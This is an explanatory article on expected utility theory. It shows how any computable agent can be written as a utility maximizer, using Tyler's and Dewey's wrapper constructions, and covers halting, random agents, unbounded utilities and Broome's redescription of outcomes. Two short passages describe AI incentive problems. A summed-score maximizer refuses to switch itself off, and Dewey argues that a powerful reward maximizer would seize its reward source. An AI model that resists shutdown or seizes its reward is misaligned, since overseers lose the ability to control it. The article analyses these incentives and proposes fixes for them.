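# Expected utility maximization with Turing-complete utility functions: what it can represent, and why short utility functions work best

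## Expected utility, agents and programs

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The best act is the one with the highest expected utility, and an agent that takes such an act is an expected utility maximizer. Philosophers mostly treat the theory as a standard for how people should decide. Economists have also used it to describe or predict how people actually decide, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that its predictions are wrong in many real-life situations.

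If a utility function can be any computer program, then for every agent whose behaviour a program could reproduce, some utility function makes that agent an expected utility maximizer. Describing an agent this way is useful when the utility function is short, but becomes unwieldy as the function gets longer.

In an essay on expected utility maximisers, Tim Tyler claimed that if utility functions can be written in a Turing-complete language (roughly, a general-purpose programming language), the expected utility framework is "capable of representing any pattern of behavioural responses that can itself be represented computationally". He included very simple agents, such as the thermostat and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner.

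### A walk with or without an umbrella

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone planning a long walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella. There are two acts, taking it and leaving it, and two states of the world that the walker cannot control, rain and no rain. The chance of rain is 0.6. The walker may end up dry but encumbered (utility 5), wet (utility 0), or dry with free hands (utility 10).

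| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

In symbols, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the outcomes, $U(o)$ is the utility of an outcome and $P_A(o)$ is its probability if the walker does $A$. Taking the umbrella wins, 5 to 4.

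The walker's choice depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities are changed to 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the walker ranks the outcomes as before. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is higher than the 4 for taking it. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act has the higher expected utility.

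If the chance of rain is $p$, leaving the umbrella is worth $10(1-p)$ under the original utilities, so taking it is better once $p$ exceeds one half. Under the altered utilities, leaving it is worth $8 - 6p$, so taking it is better only once $p$ exceeds two thirds. Two walkers who believe the same forecast, one with each set of utilities, will therefore choose differently when the chance of rain is between one half and two thirds. Someone who watched them through a year of forecasts could tell them apart from their choices alone.

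### Agents that act more than once

The walker makes a single choice. Most agents of interest make a long series of them and learn things along the way, so the definitions need a time dimension. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses a standard set-up. At each step the agent sends its environment one action from a finite set, and receives back one observation from another finite set. The record so far,

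$$h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t),$$

is the history. A complete history runs to the end of the agent's life.

An agent function, often called a policy, gives the agent's action for each history. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, distinguishes it from the agent program, which is the code that implements it. The agent function is abstract, and two very different programs can implement the same one. It still reflects slow computation, because an agent that is busy thinking at a given step performs a null action, which the function records. Russell and Subramanian count as an agent any physical thing that someone wants to view in terms of its perceptions and actions, whether or not it reasons or thinks at all.

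(Their agent function takes only the observations as input. Adding past actions makes no difference to an agent that never departs from its rule, since its past actions follow from what it observed. It does fix what the agent would do after an action that the rule would not have produced.)

A utility function assigns a number to each item in some domain, and the domain is the set of things that the function may tell apart. For the umbrella the domain had three members. For an agent that lives through many steps, it can contain every complete history. The arithmetic stays the same:

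$$EU(f) = \sum_{h} P_f(h)\,U(h)$$

Here $f$ is an agent function, $h$ ranges over complete histories, and $P_f(h)$ is the probability that $h$ occurs when the agent follows $f$. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses the same setup, in which the utility function is defined on whole trajectories and the problem is to find the policy that maximizes its expectation.

### Programs that halt and programs that do not

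A function is computable when some program, given any permitted input, stops after finitely many steps and returns the right output. For example, a thermostat's agent function is computable if it returns "heating on" when the latest reading is below 19 degrees and "heating off" otherwise. An agent is computable when its agent function is computable.

A Turing-complete language can express every computable function. Python and C are Turing-complete if one ignores the limits of real memory. The term is named after Alan Turing, who in 1936 used abstract machines to give one of the first exact definitions of computation.

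Such languages also contain programs that never halt, like one that keeps adding 1 to a positive number until the result is negative. No language can exclude all of these and keep everything else. Suppose that every program in some language halts. We can number the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, treating each as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. Let $g(n)$ be the result of running program number $n$ on the input $n$ and adding 1. We can always compute $g(n)$, because every program halts. But $g$ cannot be in the language, because if it were program number $k$, then $g(k)$ would have to equal $g(k) + 1$. The language therefore lacks at least one computable function, so it is not Turing-complete.

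Any language that can express every computable utility function also allows programs that run forever and never return a utility. Turing also proved that no program can determine in every case whether a given program halts. A proof of the representation claim therefore has to show that the particular utility functions it uses do halt.

The restriction to computable agents also has some bite, because theorists do define agents that no program can reproduce. The best known is AIXI, an idealized agent due to Marcus Hutter. As *Model-based Utility Functions* describes it, AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations and gives each a prior weight of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits. Hutter showed that AIXI maximizes the expected value of its future history, and also that it is not computable. Tyler's claim does not reach it. (This does no harm,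 since AIXI is an expected utility maximizer by definition.)

### Three uses of "utility function"

People mean at least three different things by the phrase, and it is easy to slide between them.

In decision theory, a utility function usually summarizes an agent's consistent preferences between options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), numbers can represent preferences over a finite set of options exactly when the agent can compare every pair and its preferences are transitive. Theorists use lotteries to make the differences between these numbers meaningful. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. John von Neumann and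 Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries can be represented by the expected value of some utility function if they satisfy a short list of axioms, a result that *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* restates.

On this usage, a utility function is only a numerical record of preferences the agent already has. The philosopher Wedgwood follows this usage and contrasts it with a suggestion he finds in Lara Buchak's work, that a utility function might correspond to a "real mental state" which preferences merely help to uncover. Economists and philosophers also tend to disagree about what preferences are. Many economists take them to be only patterns of choice, in which case the agent can trivially compare any two options, since it has to pick one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that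 explains the choice.

Engineers often use "utility function" to mean a component of a machine. A designer writes a function that scores possible futures, and the machine calls it when deciding what to do. The definition of AIXI has a place for such a function. In principle, one could find the utility function inside the machine and replace it with another. Many machines, however, have no such component. Russell and Subramanian use a utility function to judge how well an agent performs, but they treat it as external to the agent, whose program need not represent it.

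In the remaining usage, an observer models an agent from outside by looking for a utility function that would lead a maximizer to behave as the agent does, as the imaginary watcher of the two walkers did. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning develop algorithms for this. *Math for AI safety* describes their aim as deducing from behaviour the "effective utility" that an agent is maximizing. The survey contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward function scores the agent's actions during training and so states an objective explicitly. The trained agent's effective utility function may differ from this reward function. The survey treats the claim that they are the same as a possible assumption, and says that a theory able to predict effective utility from the training process would be an important advance.

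The representation claim is about the observer's model. For a thermostat, it requires only that a maximizer with the right utility function would do what the thermostat does after every history. The usual proof uses a utility function that runs a copy of the agent and rewards the maximizer for doing whatever the copy does. The claim does not imply that the thermostat judges some temperatures to be better than others, or that it contains a component that computes utilities. An ordinary thermostat, with a metal strip that bends as it warms, has no such component.

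Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing an action takes computation time, so no perfectly rational agent exists for any non-trivial environment. A chess program might be certain to find the right move but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. This is a serious problem for a designer who has fixed the goal in advance and wants a machine that achieves it as well as possible. The observer, however, can choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour, including delays and blunders, and can choose one on which the blunders score highest. This freedom is why the claim can be true of every computable agent, and it is also a reason to wonder how informative the claim is.

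### Long strings and short programs

Kaj Sotala raised a version of that worry in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), a post which Tyler commented on. Sotala did not deny that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences. But there are endlessly many ways to model a person, and he wanted to know which is most useful. Taking this further requires a way to measure how complex a function is.

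The usual measure is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The first million decimal digits of pi look random, but a program of a few lines can print them all, so their description length is tiny compared with the length of the string. A million rolls of a fair ten-sided die would look much the same, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself could print them.

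The measure applies to histories, agent functions and utility functions as well as to strings of digits. *Model-based Utility Functions* defines it for a history as the length of the shortest program that outputs the history's observations when given its actions. The crudest way to write down an agent function is a lookup table with a row for every possible input. For the first umbrella walker, with forecasts in whole percentages, the table has 101 rows. Three utilities and the formula for expected utility replace it.

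For an agent that only decides whether to take an umbrella, the rule "take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 50 per cent" describes the behaviour as well as a utility function does, and it is shorter. A utility function is compact when its program is much shorter than a direct description of the behaviour it explains, which requires an agent that does much more than this one.

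## How any computable agent can be written as a utility maximizer

Tim Tyler and Daniel Dewey each described a utility function that rewards a maximizer for copying a given agent. Tyler's version scores single actions, while Dewey's scores whole lives. The difference matters once the maximizer plans ahead.

### Scoring one action at a time

Tyler gave his version in the comments under Sotala's 2010 post. Call the agent to be imitated $M$. At each moment Tyler's "wrapper" does four things:

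1. It passes the current sensory input to $M$'s program, which returns an action.
2. It lists every action available at that moment.
3. It gives utility 1 to the action that $M$ returned and utility 0 to all the others.
4. It performs the action with the highest utility.

If a Roomba's program returns "turn left" after a bump, the utility function assigns 1 to turning left and 0 to turning right, reversing and stopping, so a Roomba that maximizes utility also turns left.

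Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a formal twin of this. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. (More generally, a planner turns beliefs and a utility function into actions.) Their "greedy" planner looks no further than the next action and picks the one with the highest immediate reward. For any policy $\pi$ they define

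$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the current state and $a$ an action. The greedy planner then reproduces $\pi$ exactly, since 1 is more than 0. Their policies depend only on the current state, but the state can include the whole history, so the result also covers agents with memories.

One commenter objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not decisions, because a decision usually only changes the chances of various outcomes. Tyler replied that an agent takes only one action at any moment, so it is enough to score the actions. That is enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour, but the wrapper never averages over anything uncertain, so it is hard to see where the "expected" in "expected utility" comes in. Tyler conceded this when another commenter pressed him. He thought people were expected utility maximizers too,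 but said his wrapper did not demonstrate it.

Adding up scores over time can also make the maximizer behave differently from $M$. Suppose $M$ works for two steps and switches itself off at step 3, but would work again from step 4 through step 10 if something kept it running. A maximizer that copies $M$ throughout scores 1 at each of the three steps before it ends, for a total of 3. If it instead refuses to switch off, it scores 0 at step 3 but earns seven more points by working from step 4 through step 10, for a total of 9. A maximizer that plans for the highest total therefore refuses to switch itself off. The greedy planner avoids this only because it considers just the next action.

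### Scoring a whole life

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) deals with both problems by defining agents called observation-utility maximizers. AIXI receives rewards from its environment as part of its observations. An observation-utility maximizer instead has its own utility function, which scores the history of its actions and observations, and it acts to maximize the expected score.

The representation proof appears in an earlier draft of *Learning What to Value*, where Dewey called the same agents "O-maximizers". The draft was public by 25 April 2011, when Tyler (2011) recommended it in a Usenet thread of the same title. In an appendix called "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", Dewey argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent built to collect rewards would seize control of their source. He wrote that it would have been convenient to find some characteristic behaviour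 of O-maximizers as well, but he could not, because every agent can be written as an O-maximizer. He proved this in a couple of sentences. He later had to cut four pages for the conference proceedings, and the proof seems to have been among the cuts, since a critic who had read both versions found it only in the earlier one.

Take an agent $M$ that lives for $n$ steps, and write $h_{<t}$ for the part of a history that comes before step $t$. Dewey's utility function is

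$$U_M(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = M(h_{<t}) \text{ for every step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A complete history gets utility 1 if every action in it is the one $M$ would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The program for $U_M$ runs $M$ on the empty history and compares the result with $a_1$, then runs $M$ on $(a_1, o_1)$ and compares the result with $a_2$, and so on. It returns 0 at the first mismatch, or 1 if there is none. If $M$'s program always halts, so does this one, because it calls $M$ at most $n$ times.

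Now take any probabilities at all for how the environment will respond to the agent's actions.

**Following $M$ has expected utility 1.** Whatever the agent observes, every action it takes is $M$'s action. So every complete history that can come about has utility 1, and

$$EU(M) = \sum_h P_M(h)\,U_M(h) = \sum_h P_M(h) \times 1 = 1.$$

No policy can do better, since no history has a utility above 1.

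**Departing from $M$ has expected utility 0.** Suppose the agent has matched $M$ so far and is considering an action that $M$ would not take. Every complete history that begins this way contains a mismatch and so has utility 0. The action therefore has expected utility 0, whatever the probabilities of those histories and whatever the agent does afterwards.

At each step, then, the maximizer compares an expected utility of 1 for $M$'s action with an expected utility of 0 for anything else. It takes $M$'s action at step 1, therefore also at step 2, and so on to the end of its life. (A policy that departs from $M$ only after certain observations has an expected utility, at the start, equal to the probability that those observations never come up.)

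The proof works for any beliefs, so a maximizer of $U_M$ would do what $M$ does even if it were certain that the world will end tomorrow. In the umbrella example, by contrast, a walker with fixed utilities changes her decision as the forecast changes. Some critics regard the construction as empty because the maximizer's beliefs don't affect what it does.

The off switch is no longer a problem. The life in which $M$ switches itself off at step 3 is a complete history with no mismatches, so it gets utility 1. If the maximizer stays on instead, it gets utility 0, however much work it does later.

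AI Impacts makes a weaker point in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, crediting it to the researcher Rohin Shah. Any observed history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, because the agent could have one that rates that history above all others. This point concerns a single history that has already happened, whereas Dewey's function covers everything $M$ would have done if its observations had been different, so it needs $M$'s program and not just a recording of what $M$ did.

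### After a slip

Dewey's function has a small flaw. Suppose someone flips a thermostat's switch by hand, so that the record now contains an action that the thermostat's rule would not have produced. A real thermostat goes back to its rule at the next reading. For a maximizer of $U_M$, every continuation is now worth 0, so following the rule is no better or worse than any other action from then on.

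This matters if the aim is to reproduce the whole agent function, which also covers histories that the agent would never bring about by itself. The repair is to count mismatches. Let $d(h)$ be the number of steps at which the action differs from $M$'s, and let

$$U'_M(h) = 1 - \frac{d(h)}{n}.$$

From any point on, following $M$ adds nothing to $d$, and any other course adds at least 1. The maximizer therefore strictly prefers $M$'s action after every possible history, even if it has deviated from $M$ before, and whatever it believes. In the off-switch case, obeying $M$ gives a utility of 1 and refusing once gives 0.9. Tyler's scores failed there because they rewarded each match, which gave the maximizer a reason to live longer. Penalizing each mismatch instead removes that incentive.

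### A thermostat

One example of a computable agent is a thermostat that runs for three steps. Its actions are "on" and "off", and its observations are "cold" (below 19 degrees) and "warm". Its first action, which comes before any reading, is "off". After that, it chooses "on" when the latest reading is "cold" and "off" when it is "warm".

There are two possible actions and two possible observations at each of three steps, so there are $4^3 = 64$ complete histories. The thermostat can produce only eight of them, one for each sequence of three readings. Dewey's function gives 1 to those eight and 0 to the other 56. For example, it gives 1 to

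(off, cold, on, cold, on, warm)

and 0 to

(off, cold, off, cold, on, warm),

because in the second history the heating stayed off after the first cold reading.

Suppose the maximizer has turned the heating off and then seen a cold reading. It believes the boiler is probably broken, so there is a 0.9 chance that the next reading will be cold even with the heating on. If it turns the heating on and follows the rule afterwards, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. If it leaves the heating off, its expected utility is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, so it turns the heating on. For the same reason, it then leaves the heating on if the next reading is cold and turns it off if the reading is warm.

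Suppose instead that a maximizer gets 1 if the next reading is warm and loses 0.2 for running the heating. When the boiler works, turning the heating on raises the chance of a warm reading from 0.1 to 0.8, so "on" is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and "off" is worth 0.1. When the boiler is broken, the chance stays at 0.1, so "on" is worth −0.1 and "off" is still worth 0.1. This maximizer turns the heating on only if it assigns a high enough probability to the boiler working. A real thermostat turns the heating on whether or not the boiler works, and so does the maximizer of $U_M$.

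### A machine that goes in circles

A harder case came up on LessWrong. Imagine a machine with three states that always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If each move shows a preference for the new state over the old one, then the machine prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. No assignment of numbers to the three states can match this, as it would require

$$U(B) > U(A), \quad U(C) > U(B), \quad U(A) > U(C),$$

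which makes $U(A)$ greater than itself. The commenter who proposed the machine concluded that its choices do not maximize any function of its internal state.

The reply was to let the utility of a move depend on where the machine is now:

| Present state | Move to A | Move to B | Move to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, the move the machine makes has the highest utility. Adding up the scores over time is safe here because the machine never switches off and can always earn 1 on its next move. Four moves round the circle from A earn 4, while staying at A for one move and then going round for three earns only 3. A greedy planner and a far-sighted planner therefore both go round the circle.

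Dewey's function works too. If the machine starts at A and makes six moves, there are $3^6 = 729$ sequences of states it could visit. The function assigns 1 to the sequence B, C, A, B, C, A and 0 to the other 728. The machine has only three states, but it does not need to store its history, because the history and the utility function both belong to the observer's model.

In both versions, the utility function can assign different utilities to reaching B from A and reaching B from C. Whether a utility function should be able to do this is a question about what its domain should be.

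### A proposed counterexample

Another commenter proposed a counterexample. An agent receives one of three offers with equal probability: a choice between A and B, between B and C, or between C and A. It takes A from the first offer, B from the second and C from the third. He argued that no utilities for A, B and C would make Dewey's maximizer behave this way.

He was right about utilities for A, B and C. For the agent's choices to be optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and C at least as much as A. So all three must be worth the same, and then every other way of choosing is equally good. But Dewey defined utility on the whole history, and the history includes the offer:

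| Offer | Chosen option | Utility | Rejected option | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 1 | B | 0 |
| B or C | B | 1 | C | 0 |
| C or A | C | 1 | A | 0 |

The agent's rule now has an expected utility of 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. A rule that differs on one offer has 2/3, and one that differs on all three has 0. The example does not refute the theorem, though it would refute a theorem about utility functions that depend only on the option the agent ends up with. The commenter acknowledged that utilities for pairs of offer and choice would work, but objected that they simply write the agent's decision rule into the utility function.

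Someone also suggested that the world in this example needs true randomness, which no program could supply. The theorem would still hold, because it requires only the agent to be computable, not the world, and expected utility already accounts for chance.

A third example was BartlebeyBot, an agent that answers "I would prefer not to" to everything. Its wrapper gives utility 1 only to histories in which it refuses every offer, so it can't gain utility by accepting one. It was said not to be a utility maximizer because it would refuse an offer to put it into a state with higher utility, even if we threatened to reset it for refusing. This argument assumes that the utility depends only on the state we offer, regardless of whether the agent had to accept an offer to get there.

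### Agents that never answer

The program for $U_M$ has to run $M$, so $M$'s program must halt on every history that the utility function might give it. If $M$'s program runs forever after some observation, the program for $U_M$ never returns a utility for any history that passes through that point, and any expected utility that averages over such a history is undefined.

A function is total if it has a value for every permitted input, and partial if it may lack a value for some. The theorem covers agents whose agent function is total and computable. Turing's result on halting implies that no general test can determine which agent programs compute total functions, so we have to assume that $M$ halts on every permitted input or prove it for that particular $M$.

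The condition does not rule out a physical machine with a fixed speed and a clock, even if its program can loop forever. If the machine hangs, its inaction counts as a null action. The utility function can run $M$ for exactly as many computing steps as the real machine gets before each tick, and record a null action if $M$ has not finished. This computation always halts, even if $M$'s own program would run forever.

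### Agents that toss coins

So far $M$ has given a single action for each history. Suppose instead that after some history it turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If turning left leads to an expected utility of $L$ and turning right to $R$, the mixture is worth

$$0.7L + 0.3R,$$

which lies between $L$ and $R$. If $L$ is greater, always turning left is better than mixing. If $R$ is greater, always turning right is better. Mixing is optimal only if $L = R$, and then 50/50 and 100/0 are just as good as 70/30. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) has the general result: expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some optimal policy always puts all its weight on one action.

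A utility function can therefore make the 70/30 agent optimal, but not the only optimal agent. Rewarding long histories in which about 70 per cent of the turns are to the left doesn't help, because a maximizer could also earn that reward by turning left seven times, then right three times, and repeating. Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour have run into the same limit. When *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models agents as optimal, it uses only the set of actions that an agent takes in each state and ignores how often the agent takes each one, because those frequencies would not normally carry information about the reward.

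A different planner can recover the odds. A Boltzmann-rational agent is more likely to choose better actions than worse ones. In the simplest version, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^v$, where $v$ is its value. Odds of 70 to 30 then correspond to a gap of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, between the values of left and right. This is a good model of a noisy agent, but the agent takes the worse action 30 per cent of the time, so it isn't a maximizer.

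The other way is to include the source of randomness in the history. Suppose the agent rolls a ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and turns left on 0 to 6 and right on 7 to 9. If we count the roll as an observation, the agent function is deterministic again, because each roll determines the turn. Dewey's utility function gives 1 to histories in which every turn follows this rule, so the maximizer turns left 70 per cent of the time. Most software doesn't need this step, because computers usually produce "random" numbers by running a deterministic program from a starting value called a seed. An agent that uses these numbers already has a computable agent function once we include the seed in its program.

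The theorem fails for an agent that is genuinely random and whose random bits are not recorded in the history. One defender of the construction on LessWrong denied that such agents exist, arguing that the real world contains no uncomputable random number generators. Recording the bits in the history is a much simpler fix, because it doesn't depend on such a strong claim about physics.

### Lives without end

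Everything above assumes that the agent lives for $n$ steps. With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many complete histories, so the expected utility is a finite sum and is always defined. Theorists often prefer agents that live forever, which need more care.

A program that halts can read only a finite part of an endless history. Peter de Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, therefore calls a utility function on endless sequences computable if programs can calculate upper and lower bounds for it from the part seen so far, and the bounds converge to its true value as more of the sequence is read. Dewey's function fails this test. However long an agent has matched $M$, it might depart from it at the next step, so the lower bound stays at 0 even for a history whose utility is 1.

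We can fix this by weighting the mismatches. The utility starts at 1, and we subtract 1/2 for a mismatch at step 1, 1/4 at step 2, 1/8 at step 3 and so on. After $k$ steps, the remaining penalties add up to at most $2^{-k}$, so the bounds converge as required. After any history, following $M$ adds no further penalty and every departure adds one, so the maximizer still does what $M$ does. *Model-based Utility Functions* similarly keeps utilities between 0 and 1 and discounts later steps with weights that have a finite sum.

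The weighted function is also continuous, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires this of a utility function in order to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. It gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise, in which the agent ought to take a certain action eventually but always does better to wait one more step. Every policy is then worse than some other policy, and there is nothing for a maximizer to be. (Dewey's function is not continuous on endless histories, but it does have an optimal policy, which is to follow $M$.)

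Unbounded utilities cause a different problem, because they can make the expected utility infinite or undefined. For example, an endless list of possible worlds could have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each world then contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. If the utilities are instead 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, the contributions are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and the expected utility is undefined because the running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

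De Blanc shows that a very broad class of agents cannot avoid this by choosing the probabilities sensibly. Such an agent gives every computable environment a nonzero probability, with a computable lower limit on each one. Its utility depends on what it perceives, and for any level of utility, a program can find perceptions that guarantee more. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

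The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Given an ordered list of all programs, let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs produces before halting. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Some environments run one of these programs, take the number it produces, and show the agent a sequence of perceptions worth at least that much, whatever the agent does. The utilities of these environments grow like $B$, but their probabilities can shrink only at a computable rate because of the lower limit. The probability times the utility is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many of them, so the expected utility sum cannot converge. This happens under every policy, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

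De Blanc considers several ways to avoid undefined expected utilities. The agent could give up some of its hypotheses about the environment, or have a utility function that is uncomputable or depends on something other than the agent's perceptions. He thinks the simplest may be to use a bounded utility function, for which the expected utility always exists.

The wrapper construction already keeps utility bounded. It assigns only 0 or 1, so the expected utility is the probability that the agent never departs from $M$, which is finite. The weighted version also stays between 0 and 1, so its expected utility is finite too. Every computable agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function, but de Blanc's theorem implies that the converse fails, because some programs that look like valid utility functions give an agent with broad enough beliefs no well-defined expected utility to maximize.

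## What the utility function is allowed to depend on

The wrapper construction is general because of its utility function's domain as much as its programming language. Dewey's function scores complete histories, so it can assign different utilities to any two of them. A utility function that depends on less information cannot represent some behaviour, even if it is written in a Turing-complete language.

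Suppose the utility function of the three-step thermostat may depend only on the last reading, cold or warm. Whatever programming language it is written in, the function can only rate warm higher, rate cold higher or rate them the same. If running the heating always raises the chance of a warm reading, a maximizer that rates warm higher will turn the heating on at the last step even when the room is already warm, and one that rates cold higher will leave it off even when the room is cold. The thermostat does neither, because it heats only when the room is cold. If warm and cold have the same utility, the thermostat's rule is optimal, but so is every other rule.

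A utility function over complete histories can represent any agent function, because an agent's action can depend only on what it has done and observed. Letting utility depend on more than the history would add no new behaviour, but it would add new goals. For example, someone might want beautiful things to exist in places that nobody will ever see, and no function of her own observations can express that.

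### Four axioms for fixed outcomes

Decision theorists usually fix the outcomes first and then work out which preferences expected utility allows. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did this for lotteries over a given set of outcomes. Write $P \preceq Q$ when the agent considers $Q$ at least as good as $P$. The axioms, as *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* explains them, amount to these four:

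- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $P \preceq Q$ or $Q \preceq P$ (or both, if the agent is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if $P \preceq Q$ and $Q \preceq R$, then $P \preceq R$.
- Independence: if $P \preceq Q$, then $\alpha P + (1-\alpha)R \preceq \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)R$ for every lottery $R$ and every probability $\alpha$. In other words, adding the same chance of the same alternative to both sides does not reverse a preference.
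- Continuity: if $P \prec Q \prec R$, where $\prec$ means "is strictly worse than", then some gamble between $P$ and $R$ is worse than $Q$, and some gamble between them is better than $Q$. Both gambles must leave some chance of $P$ and some chance of $R$.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function $u$ on the outcomes such that

$$P \preceq Q \iff E_P[u] \le E_Q[u].$$

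Each axiom excludes something. Completeness excludes a person who cannot compare two careers at all, even to call them equal. Transitivity excludes the machine that goes from A to B to C and back to A, if its three states are the outcomes. Continuity excludes someone who would like an extra dollar but would not accept any risk of death to get it, however small. (Let $P$ be dying, $Q$ living and $R$ living with the extra dollar. Every gamble between $P$ and $R$ is worse for her than $Q$.)

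Independence is a less obvious requirement, and some goals violate it. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) describes the goal of bringing something about with a probability of at least one half, with no credit for a higher probability. An agent with this goal is indifferent between certain success and a fair coin toss for success, since both reach the threshold. If each option is then replaced by certain failure with probability one half, the first becomes a 50 per cent chance of success, which still reaches the threshold, and the second becomes a 25 per cent chance, which does not. The agent now strictly prefers the first, so it violates independence. No utilities for success and failure can reproduce these preferences. If the two utilities differ, certain success and the coin toss have different expected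 utilities, so the agent should not be indifferent between them. If the two utilities are equal, the agent should be indifferent between all options.

### Maurice and the mountains

All these exclusions depend on how we describe the outcomes. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, a traveller whose preferences are circular. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks that turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly.

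With three outcomes, Maurice violates transitivity. But he can reply that staying at home when the alternative was Rome is a different thing from staying at home after turning down the mountains. Suppose we count these as separate outcomes and assign utilities as follows:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, when the alternative was Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, after turning down mountaineering | 0 |

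Maurice now maximizes utility in all three choices. The same method removes any violation, because we can always include more of the situation in the description of the outcome. For example, the agent with the 50 per cent threshold no longer violates independence if success by coin toss and success for certain count as different outcomes. But if we may always redescribe outcomes this way, the axioms don't rule out any pattern of choice.

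Broome therefore proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to care about cowardice, the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, and Maurice's preferences are not intransitive. It is not rational to care whether the rejected destination has a four-letter name, so a traveller who had the same circle of preferences for that reason alone would have intransitive preferences.

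One objection is that this limit makes the axioms depend on a prior theory of what it is rational to care about, which many people hope to do without. On a view that goes back to Hume, no preference is irrational on its own, and reason only requires our preferences to be consistent with each other. A Humean therefore cannot rule out the four-letter excuse. Broome accepts this consequence and uses it against the Humeans. He argues that without some limits on what we may rationally prefer, the requirement of consistency doesn't rule anything out.

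The redescribed outcomes also require preferences that no choice could reveal. Completeness requires Maurice to compare the two ways of staying at home, but nobody can offer him a choice between them, because which one he gets depends on what else was on offer. This is a serious problem for an economist who takes preferences to be nothing more than patterns of choice, but less so for a philosopher who takes them to be judgments, since Maurice can presumably judge that one evening at home would be more shameful than the other.

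An observer who only wants to describe behaviour doesn't need Broome's limit, and the wrapper construction doesn't use it. The construction gives two histories different utilities whenever one of them contains a mismatch with the agent's program, whether or not anyone could rationally care about the mismatch. So it can describe both Maurice and the traveller who counts letters.

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, cite a theorem by Grabiszewski that generalizes this point. The theorem covers decision problems with finitely many states and outcomes, where the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and monotonic (roughly, the agent does not prefer an act that gives worse results). In any such problem, the states and outcomes can be redefined in a way that preserves all the preferences and gives them an expected utility representation. Blume and colleagues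 conclude that the claim that someone maximizes expected utility gets its empirical content from what the states and outcomes mean.

### When the options are programs

Blume and colleagues build their theory on this freedom. Economists normally write down the states of the world and the outcomes before they ask what an agent prefers, although real decisions rarely come with either. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, the agent instead has preferences over small programs, such as "if the price is below $600, then buy 100 shares, else buy none". They prove that the states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities can all be constructed from these preferences.

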